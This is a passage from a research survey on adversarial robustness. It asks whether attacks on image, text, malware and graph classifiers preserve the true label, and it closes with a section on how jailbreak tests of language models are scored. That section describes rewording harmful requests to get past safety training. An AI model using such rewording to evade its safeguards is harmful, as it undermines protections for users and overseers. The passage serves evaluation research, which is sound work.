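The judgements behind LPIPS have the same limitation. In BAPPS, people compared versions of a single small patch distorted by, for example, blur, noise or altered colours. These changes rarely turn one object into another, so the judgements are little evidence of where one class ends and another begins. NIGHTS covers differences in pose, shape, colour and number of items, which is closer to comparing meaning. But a red car may still look more like a red van in the same position than like a blue car seen from behind, even though the two cars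 belong to the same class.

LPIPS also averages over the whole picture, so replacing a small object may add little to the distance. Suppose a bird fits in a 36 × 36 patch of a 224 × 224 photograph, which is about 2.6% of the area. Even if an attacker replaces every feature in that patch with an entirely different one, and the features elsewhere stay the same, the AlexNet distance is at most

$$\sqrt{0.026\times 10}\approx 0.51$$

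This is almost exactly the budget of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. The estimate is rough because the deeper layers also respond to a patch's surroundings, which would raise the distance, and any features the bird shares with its replacement would lower it. But it shows that a perceptual budget can have the same problem with small objects as ℓ2.

An LPIPS budget small enough to keep changes invisible would normally preserve any label that people decide by looking. A larger budget might allow both a harmless recolouring of the bird and its replacement by a pineapple. PAT would then train the classifier to answer "bird" for both, and Laidlaw and colleagues would count that answer as correct in their tests. Tramèr and colleagues' alignment proof implies that no refinement of LPIPS can fully separate the two cases without solving the classification problem itself. To find out whether a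 budget of 0.5 preserves labels, researchers would have to show people the altered pictures and ask what they see.

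## How is the label checked when an attack has no norm bound?

In an unrestricted attack, the attacker may change anything, including the object in the picture. Recolouring a whole photograph, or generating a new one, can exceed any limit on pixel changes and still leave people in no doubt about what the picture shows. Researchers can start by assuming that a small perturbation keeps the label the same, but after an unrestricted attack somebody has to establish what the finished picture shows.

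### How attackers try to keep the label

The first colour-based attack, SemanticAdv, tries up to 1,000 shifts of a picture's hue and saturation, leaving the brightness component unchanged. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into regions, such as walls or sky, and gives them colours that such regions have in real photographs. A third attack, cAdv, recolours parts of the picture with a colourisation network. All three rely on the object's shape to preserve the label, but shape is not enough when two classes differ by colour. For example, ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, and a Granny Smith recoloured red is no longer recognisable as one.

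Other attackers change an object's texture or an attribute of a face, such as hair colour. A change of hair colour doesn't affect the label if it is the person's name, but it does if the label is "blond". A change of texture may also affect the label, since a horse with a zebra's stripes might well pass for a zebra.

Such edits can usually preserve the correct label. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) used an image generator to make 2,400 attacked pictures with altered style and 2,400 with altered noise, which changes less of the picture. Three workers labelled each picture, and their majority answer matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style pictures and 99.7% of the noise pictures. In a few cases, the coarser style changes made the picture unrecognisable or led workers to name another class.

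Many recent attacks use diffusion models. These often work on a compressed description of a picture, called its latent representation, which an attacker can alter and then turn back into an image. An attack called ACA limits the size of the change to this description. That is a norm budget again, and it has the same weakness, because a small change in the description can alter the picture's content. DiffAttack tries to hold the picture's structure in place by constraining the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another and to the words describing it. AdvPP samples pictures from a product of two probabilities:

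$$p(x')\ \propto\ p_{\text{fools the model}}(x')\times p_{\text{keeps the meaning}}(x'\mid x)$$

The second factor comes from a generative model trained on changes that its designers considered harmless. If the model is too permissive, the product can favour pictures that actually show the wrong class.

### Pictures made from scratch

An attacker doesn't need an original picture at all. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of someone who manufactures a new stop sign, with a different font or size, instead of putting stickers on an old one. They trained a generator g that turns a class y and a list of random numbers z into a picture, then searched for values of z that make the following sum small:

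$$-\log f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid g(z,y))\;+\;\lambda_1\,(\text{drift of } z \text{ from its random start})\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The first term rewards pictures that the attacked model f misclassifies, and the second keeps the search from always ending at the same picture. The last term is meant to preserve the label by rewarding pictures that a second classifier, c, still puts in class y. But c can misclassify a picture too, and *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a picture c puts in class y may not look realistic to people.

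Song and colleagues had five workers label each picture and took the majority answer. Workers could also choose "N/A" if a picture showed no valid class. The researchers made 10,000 digits to attack each of two certified MNIST classifiers, and in every case the classifier's output differed from the intended class. The workers' majority matched the intended class for 86.6% of the digits in one set and 88.8% in the other. The remaining 11% to 13% do not count as successful attacks, because the classifier may have been right or the digit may have been unreadable.

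Agreement was much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, probably because a single stroke can't vary much before it starts to look like something else. Without the workers, Song and colleagues would have counted about half of these pictures as the classifiers' mistakes, even though people didn't see a 1 in them.

In a separate test, people saw a generated digit next to a real one and had to pick out the generated one. They succeeded 76.8% of the time for one set and 78.2% for the other. So people could often tell that a digit was generated, even though they usually gave it the intended label.

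Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, deliberately bring the picture closer to the wrong class. They start from the observation that ordinary mistakes often come from context. For example, a model that associates sharks with the ocean may misclassify a shark lying on sand. At each step of generation, their method adds three pulls:

$$(1-\mu)\,\omega\,(\text{true class})\;+\;\mu\,\rho\,(\text{both classes together})\;+\;s\,(\text{fooling the classifier})$$

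Here ω, ρ and s set the strengths, and μ rises from 0 to 1 as the attacker shifts weight from the true class to a mixture of both classes. The risk to the label grows with μ, because an image that clearly shows both classes has two correct labels, so the model's "wrong" answer is acceptable.

Other attacks, such as *ScoreAdv* (2025), also use the attacked model to steer each step of generation. Collins and colleagues note that such steering can add only faint noise to the picture the generator would have made anyway. To avoid this, they show the classifier several transformed copies of the picture, such as cropped or rotated ones. Faint noise seldom survives these transformations, so the attack has to add visible features of the wrong class. These features make the attack work on more models, but they also make it more important for a human to check the label.

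### A contest that counts only clear pictures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human judges label the attacker's picture directly, so nobody has to decide whether the attack preserved an earlier label. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture, including one they edited, generated or found. They win if the judges unanimously agree that the picture shows one of the two and the model answers with the other.

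The judges label the finished picture, regardless of what it showed before the attack. If an attacker turns a picture of a bicycle into a picture of a bird, the correct answer is "bird", and a model that still answers "bicycle" loses. This amounts to the error-region definition with people as the oracle, so it counts both invariance errors and sensitivity errors.

At least three judges say whether the picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. They can answer "definitely yes" or "definitely no", or give a best guess either way. A definite answer also means the judge is confident no other judge will guess the opposite. The picture counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle must also be real, not a toy or drawing, and it must be complete, unobstructed and fill at least half of the picture.

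A defender who thinks an accepted picture is ambiguous can appeal to a review board. The main prize goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days, but only after the board confirms that the pictures the judges rejected were invalid. Models can abstain on any attack but on at most 20% of a set of ordinary pictures, so a model can't win by abstaining on everything.

Under this rule, a model can't lose over a picture that people find doubtful, but many real mistakes don't count either. For example, a bicycle partly hidden by a lamp post is easy to recognise, but a model could confidently call it a bird without penalty. A winning model would have shown its reliability only on very clear pictures.

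Three judges can also agree by chance. If half of all people would be certain that a picture shows a bird, three independent judges would all be certain one time in eight. Attackers may submit ten pictures a day, and if all ten were like this, there would be a 74% chance that at least one got past the judges. This makes the appeals process an important part of the rule.

Unanimity is harder to reach with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are similar. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) used a majority vote. Five people compared each successful adversarial picture with the original and decided whether the meaning had changed. If most thought it had, the picture scored zero. Otherwise, its score depended on a separate rating of its visual quality, so a visible edit lowered the score without disqualifying the picture. The results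 table gives only the combined scores, which don't show how many pictures changed meaning.

The winning team used norm-bounded noise, as described in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). It tried ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 and took the smallest that fooled a separate group of models. Small changes were a good way to satisfy the judges, even though there was no limit on their size.

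### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to test the claim that unrestricted attacks go unnoticed. They start with a photograph that has exactly one correct label, which the model gives. An altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The most common human label is the same as for the original.
2. The model's answer differs from that label.
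3. People's average rating of how modified it looks is close to their average for real photographs, within 0.2 points on the study's scale.

The definition leaves out pictures made from scratch, because they have no original.

The researchers chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single labelled object and had no obvious filters or watermarks. They ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ℓ∞ = 4/255. After passing a colour-vision test and showing that they could spot edited pictures, 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attacks on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

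An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of pictures look alike, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions:

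$$-0.2\;\le\;\text{average for real photographs}-\text{average for attacked ones}\;\le\;0.2$$

To choose the tolerance, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. Across these groups, the average rating of the real photographs differed from its usual value by almost 0.2 at most.

| Attack | Photographs on which it fooled the model | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Gap |
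|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SemanticAdv (colour)** | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| **cAdv (colour)** | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| **NCF (colour)** | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| **DiffAttack (diffusion)** | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| **AdvPP (diffusion)** | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| **ACA (diffusion)** | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed, and even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the tolerance. The real photographs also got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, presumably because subtler edits made participants suspicious of all the images. A seventh attack, based on the method that won the 2021 competition, failed too, with a gap of 1.01. It fooled the model on only 3.6% of the photographs.

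Participants knew they were looking for edits and had just studied examples, so a casual viewer might miss many of the changes. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that fooling a robust model may require more obvious edits than fooling the ordinary models in earlier papers did.

### What the raters were not asked

The participants judged only how modified each picture looked, not what it showed. The study therefore tested the third condition of its definition but not the first, and it counted the model as wrong whenever the model's answer differed from the original label. If an attack turned a picture of a lizard into a picture of something else, the model's new answer might have been correct.

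The study gives some indirect evidence that the most obviously edited pictures weren't the most likely to lose their original label. Fazlija and colleagues ran four other ImageNet classifiers on the attacked pictures. People rated the NCF pictures as the most obviously modified, yet three of these classifiers still gave the original label for 85% to 92% of them, so most of the objects were probably still recognisable despite their strange colours. The ACA pictures looked less modified to people, but the same three classifiers gave the original label for only 30% to 36% of them.

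Fazlija and colleagues describe the ACA pictures as new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals, usually with the main object in an abstract form. Some may have lost their label or gained a new one. But ACA may also be good at fooling many networks at once, and we can't use the classifiers' answers to distinguish between these explanations.

People could check the labels, and the pictures are public. Participants in the study took about seven seconds per picture, so having five people each check 500 pictures would take just under five hours of paid time in total. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, that would cost less than £45 before fees. Deciding whether a picture still shows a particular breed of dog might take longer, but it would still cost little compared with the original experiments.

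Until someone does this, the attacks' success rates are upper limits on how often they caused a real mistake. The model may still have made a real mistake when an attack failed the imperceptibility test, because a lizard with bright red skin may still plainly be a lizard. Visible edits also matter because not every attacker needs to hide them.

### Can software replace the raters?

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215 ($293). Fazlija and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the pictures on the same scale with similar instructions, which costs about $4.90 for 2,966 pictures. They then combined eight automated measures of image quality into a single score, with each measure worth up to five points.

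| Attack | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Attacked pictures GPT-4o rated as modified | Automated score (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SemanticAdv** | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% | 21 |
| **cAdv** | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% | 19 |
| **NCF** | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% | 31 |
| **DiffAttack** | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% | 21 |
| **AdvPP** | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% | 17 |
| **ACA** | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% | 11 |

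GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's on four of the attacks, and it rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. It did badly on AdvPP, the subtlest attack, whose pictures it rated as real on average. GPT-4o is therefore a cheap way to reject crude attacks, but a good rating from it is weak evidence that people won't notice the edit.

NCF got the best automated score, although people found its pictures the most obviously modified. This may be partly because the attacks produced different numbers of pictures. One of the eight measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the features of all the attacked pictures with those of all the originals. NCF produced about 2,735 successful attacks and AdvPP only 241, too few to include most of the classes in the originals. Estimates of this distance also tend to be too high when there are few pictures.

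Measures that compare each attacked picture with its own original avoid this problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS. TOPIQ followed people's ratings most consistently. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but between −0.06 and 0.27 for the other five attacks.

These results don't show whether software can check the label, because GPT-4o answered the same question as the participants and never named a class. The closest evidence is Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 study, in which GPT-4 recognised the original class less often than people did. If GPT-4 had been the only rater, the researchers would have counted many more pictures as having lost their label.

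Newer models may do much better, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of them on this task. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' automated judge agreed with people on 297 of 300 answers to questions about pictures, but it was given the benchmark's correct answer each time and only had to decide whether another model's answer matched. If an attack had changed the picture so that the benchmark's answer was no longer correct, the judge might have marked a correct reply as wrong.

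A model that always gave the right label could replace the classifier under test, which is the same circularity that Tramèr and colleagues found in aligned distances. An imperfect model can still be a useful checker, but only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. This isn't guaranteed, since all four additional classifiers in the SCOOTER study departed from the original label on 53% of the ACA pictures that people had rated. A laboratory could use a model to label every attacked picture, then ask people to label the ones where the model disagrees with the original label, plus a random sample of the rest.

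## What counts as a preserved label in text, software and graphs?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that two different sentences are never completely indistinguishable. Text therefore has no equivalent of faint pixel noise. Even the smallest edit changes a character that a reader can see, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

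### Swapping one word

Suppose a review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and its correct label is "negative". If we replace "hardly" with "scarcely", the label stays the same. "Just" can also mean nearly the same as "hardly", as in "I could just see it", but "just memorable" sounds more like praise. Both edits change one word, so they count equally toward a limit on the number of changed words.

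The second swap comes from a real attack, TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Here the classifier was BERT, a language network trained further to sort reviews into positive and negative. The swap moved it from 84% confidence in "negative" to almost 100% confidence in "positive". Morris and colleagues print this example and many others, including the following.

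| Original | After the attack | Model's answer | What a reader would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Skip the film"** | "Skip the films" | Changes to positive | Still negative |
| **"yet hardly memorable"** | "yet just memorable" | Changes to positive | Unclear, since the review also calls the film "a ho-hum affair" |
| **"a story powerful enough"** | "a story pompous enough" | Changes to negative | Negative |

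All three count as successful attacks, but only the first is clearly a mistake by the model. In the third, the review had turned into a complaint, and the model's prediction seems to reflect that change.

### Stricter checks on meaning

Morris and colleagues tested two word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They randomly sampled 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and data set. Ten online workers compared each altered text with the original and rated, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

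Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. Both attacks represent each word as a vector and measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. TextFooler accepts a replacement word if its similarity to the original is at least 0.5, while TFAdjusted requires at least 0.9. TFAdjusted also requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejects new grammatical errors. They chose both of TFAdjusted's thresholds by asking people which swaps preserved meaning.

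| Data set | TextFooler's success rate | TFAdjusted's success rate | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMDB (film reviews)** | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| **Yelp (reviews of services)** | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| **MR (single sentences from film reviews)** | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| **SNLI (pairs of sentences)** | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
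| **MNLI (pairs of sentences)** | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

The stricter comparison of words caused most of the drop. Removing that comparison raised the success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

This evidence doesn't establish that most of TextFooler's attacks changed the correct label. The workers judged meaning, not whether a review was positive or negative, and a negative review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative. The workers also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the same rating. The thresholds apply to every swap, so they can exclude harmless ones too.

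An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

### How readers label attacked reviews

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran nine word-swapping attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Each of 378 participants then labelled five attacked texts and five unaltered ones as positive or negative. No participant saw two versions of the same text.

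Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. The results varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Attacked texts that got the original label |
|---|---|
| **BAE** | 55.4% |
| **CLARE** | 55.4% |
| **PSO** | 63.5% |
| **BERTAttack** | 71.1% |
| **PWWS** | 74.8% |
| **FGA** | 84.2% |
| **TextFooler** | 85.9% |
| **Kuleshov** | 86.8% |
| **IGA** | 87.5% |

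For the last four, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. TextFooler is one of these four, although Morris and colleagues' workers were on average unsure whether it preserved meaning. Many of the attacks that TFAdjusted rules out therefore probably left the sentiment intact.

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence. A word can fit and still reverse the sentiment of a review, as when "awful" replaces "good" in "the food was good". This may explain the low scores of BAE and CLARE.

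Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants would put 28.1% of the attacked texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. That difference doesn't show how many texts changed label, because participants had only two options. If the attacks reversed the label of some texts and left the rest as readable as before, reversing about 22% would produce the same increase in disagreement. If they made some texts so confusing that people guessed, it would take about 44%. A "cannot tell" option would have helped separate these cases.

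The attacks changed up to 40% of the words, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label. Limiting the attacks to fewer words would therefore have done little to preserve the label, though it would have made them harder to notice, since people suspected tampering more often when more words had changed.

Choosing replacements from a set of approved synonyms doesn't guarantee that the label is preserved. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labelled sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their answers stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the sentences an attack had constructed to make the model vulnerable to the swap.

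### Models that ignore a reversal

Training a classifier to ignore synonym swaps can also make it ignore words that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this with two kinds of attack. One replaces words with synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer, while the other replaces a single word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. In one example, a model correctly judged that two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems were duplicates. It gave the same answer, with 97.6% confidence, after the second kind of attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of the questions.

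The table shows results for BERT on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Lower success rates are better.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Success of synonym swaps | Success of swaps with opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| **With random synonym swaps** | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| **Balanced** | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

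The middle row shows the same problem in text as in robust digit classifiers, which gained nominal robustness but made more invariance errors. The balanced method trains the network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and very differently from its antonym version. It loses some protection against synonym swaps but does better than ordinary training on both attacks.

The last column assumes that replacing a word with its opposite changes the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans acknowledge that this is not always true. In their example, someone says that the weather is great and suggests going out. Replacing "great" with "bad" leaves the suggestion in place, so the sentence still implies that they should do something outdoors. The researchers picked tasks where such swaps usually change the answer, so the comparison between training methods is more reliable than the individual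 rates.

### Edits that people make to change the label

People can avoid this uncertainty by changing the label deliberately. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest", and the review's rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%.

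They then trained classifiers on about 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half rewritten versions.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| **Linear** | Originals and rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| **BERT** | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| **BERT** | Originals and rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% |

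The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It had learned, for example, that "romantic" suggests a positive review and "horror" a negative one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so the words now appeared in reviews with the opposite label. Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data removed the correlation between these words and the label. Rotating handwritten digits, by contrast, did not remove the correlation between the number of bright pixels and the label.

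A classifier might instead learn to recognise the workers' style. BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, so some clues were available. But training on both kinds also improved accuracy on reviews that no worker had rewritten. On Amazon reviews, for example, BERT scored 85.1% after training on both kinds and 80.0% after training on originals only.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use similar edits to test models. A contrast set is a small group of inputs close to one test example, usually with different correct labels. Experts on ten data sets, often the people who had created them, wrote the edits by hand without looking at a model's answers. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because adversarial edits are supposed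 to preserve the label.

A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly, including the original. On IMDB, BERT classified 93.8% of original reviews and 84.2% of edited ones correctly, but it got both versions right for only 77.8% of reviews. This implies that for roughly 16% of the reviews, it kept its original answer after the edit changed the label. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to read.

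Consistency was much lower on some other tasks. One tested whether a parser could tell which word a phrase belongs to, as in "we ate spaghetti with forks" and "we ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of the sets.

A contrast set can expose a model's errors but can't prove that there are none nearby, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. It contains only the few edits that an expert thought of, with no search for the worst one. But it does test whether a model changes its answer when a small edit changes the correct one, which most attacks leave out. Each edit took one to three minutes for most of the data sets.

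### Programs that behave the same

Malware is defined by its behaviour, so an attacker can edit a malicious program heavily without changing its correct label, as long as the program still does the same things.

But many attacks in research never change a program. A malware classifier usually works from a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, and the researcher changes the numbers on that list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is not enough, because there is generally no way to turn an altered list back into a program. There may be no working program that matches the list, and so nothing to label. Changing the real program to alter one feature also tends to alter others.

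Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack by what happens to the program itself, and ask researchers to state four things:

- **Available changes:** what the attacker can do to the program, such as adding code but not removing any.
- **Preserved behaviour:** what the program must still do afterwards.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Resistance to preprocessing:** whether the changes survive routine steps such as removing unused code.

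The second condition preserves the label. An attacker can meet it by construction, using only changes that are known to have no effect on what the program does. Otherwise, someone has to compare the two programs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through a set of tests. The original z and the altered program z′ count as equivalent if

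$$\text{behaviour}_\tau(z)=\text{behaviour}_\tau(z')\quad\text{for every test } \tau$$

Tests compare two versions of a program only under the conditions they cover. Suppose a program deletes files on one day of the year, and an edit accidentally disables the deletion. If every test runs on another day, the two versions will seem equivalent even though the edited one is harmless. A classifier that calls it harmless would be right, but the researcher would count this as a successful attack.

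Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that an earlier attack on Android malware had this kind of problem, because many of the altered apps failed and the changes could significantly alter what a program did. They designed a new attack to avoid such damage and tested it with a collection of about 170,000 apps. They report that the attack took minutes per app and evaded both a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of that classifier. They also argue that a limit on the number of changed features matters less for attacks on real programs. That makes sense if the label depends on behaviour, since the limit was only a stand-in for keeping the label unchanged.

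As a defence, *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) recommends that detectors rely less on surface details of the code and more on behaviour that stays the same across versions of a program, such as unauthorised access to data.

### Graphs with a known answer

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. The nodes might be research papers, where the links are citations and each paper's label is its topic. An attacker adds or removes links to make a classifier give a node the wrong label, and the attack's budget is usually a limit on the number of links changed. People can't check the result by looking at a large graph.

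Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of a link if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives each node about four links on average. Each node also has features drawn from a bell curve for its class. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate the most likely class of any node before or after an attack, and they use this calculation as the labelling oracle.

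Each link to a class A node multiplies the odds of class A over class B by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, the two extra class A links give odds of 4.2², or about 18 to 1, for class A. If an attacker adds three links to class B nodes, the odds from the links become 4.2 to 1 for class B. Unless the node's features point strongly to class A, class B is now the most likely class, and a classifier should predict B.

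The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues added links to nodes in the other class. The columns differ in how informative the features are.

| Links added | Weak features | Medium features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| **2** | 25.7% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| **3** | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| **4** | 66.6% | 47.0% | 9.8% |
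| **As many as the node already has** | 55.4% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| **Two more than it already has** | 99.4% | 80.5% | 24.8% |
| **Best possible accuracy without using links** | 68.4% | 83.4% | 97.5% |

With weak or medium features, even small budgets therefore allow many changes to the true label. Some common budgets are looser still, because they limit only the total number of changes across the graph. On a graph with 5,278 links, a 5% budget allows 263 link changes, and the attacker can make all of them around a few nodes.

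Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it keeps a correct answer after a change that makes another class the right one. This is an invariance error under another name. They measure how much of a classifier's apparent robustness comes from such cases:

$$\text{over-robustness}=1-\frac{\text{changes withstood while the true class stays the same}}{\text{all changes withstood}}$$

Both counts are averages relative to each node's number of links. If a classifier withstands ten changes on average, but the true class stays the same for only seven of them, its over-robustness is 30%.

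In a test of a standard graph network with fairly weak features and an attack budget equal to the node's number of links, 30.3% of the network's measured robustness was over-robustness. The figure fell to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy, when the network also used the known labels of neighbouring nodes. Under a stronger attack aimed at the network's own weaknesses, it was 11.4%, because the network more often gave a wrong answer before the true class changed.

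Gosch and colleagues also found that allowing for label changes did not change the ranking of classifiers under strong attacks, but could change it a lot under weak ones. This gives some support to the rankings from existing benchmarks that use strong attacks.

The oracle in these experiments returns the class that the evidence now favours, which isn't always the node's true class. If someone adds false citations to a chemistry paper, the paper is still about chemistry, even if its citations now suggest physics. A classifier that still answers "chemistry" would be correct, though it might be ignoring evidence that is useful in other cases. Over-robustness is a clear error only when the links determine the label or when they changed for genuine reasons.

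Real graphs have no known oracle to give the true label after a change, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora-ML, a graph of research papers, the median node with only one link kept its predicted label through more than ten changes to the graph. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable cases show over-robustness, where the prediction stays the same even though the true label has changed, but they can't confirm it.

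### Harmful requests to language models

Safety tests for language models raise the same question. A tester rewords a request that a model should refuse and checks whether the model now answers. A rewording that gets around the model's safety training is called a jailbreak. The usual score, the attack success rate, is the share of requests for which the attack works.

Rewording a request can change what it asks for. If a request for help with a burglary becomes a general question about how locks work, the correct response may change from a refusal to an answer. A test that counts every answer as a failure would then wrongly fail a model that answers the new question. It would also give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, just as nominal robust accuracy rewards a classifier for keeping an answer that is no longer correct.

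The reply needs checking too, because a model can avoid refusing without giving any real help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores whether a reply contains useful information related to the forbidden request. It reports that earlier automated scoring methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks work. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it gives a poor answer instead of refusing.

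In the version of the score that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses, a second language model reads the request and the final reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (1) or not (0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refusal})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}}{2}$$

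A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. A test that checked only for refusals would count it as a complete success for the attacker. Under the instructions that *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help with the request, so it scores zero even if it sounds willing.

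The judge can catch a changed request this way only if it sees the original wording. If it saw only the harmless question about locks, it could give a good explanation full marks, but with the original request for help with a burglary it could assess whether the explanation would help a burglar. Some cases would still be unclear, because a correct answer to an innocent question can also be of some use to a criminal. A tester should therefore check separately whether the reworded request still calls for a refusal.

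The rubric also does not score whether the reply is correct. In the version printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), the judge must comment on errors in the reply, but the numerical ratings cover only refusal, convincingness and specificity. A detailed, confident and wrong answer could therefore score highly even though it would be useless for the original aim. The judge must also choose the higher rating when unsure, which may be sensible for a safety test but makes attacks look more successful.

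## Does an attack have to be imperceptible, and what should a robustness claim state?

Someone who rewords a harmful request to get past a language model's safety training doesn't need to hide the rewording, because only the model has to read it. Yet many researchers treat concealment as part of the definition of an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that an attack on images or text be hard for people to notice, and relies on automatic measures because asking people is slow and expensive.

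Whether an attack should have to be imperceptible depends on what the test is for. A researcher may want the simplest test that exposes a flaw, and an engineer may want to know whether a real attacker would succeed. Either may just want to know whether the model's answers are right.

### Small perturbations as a minimum test

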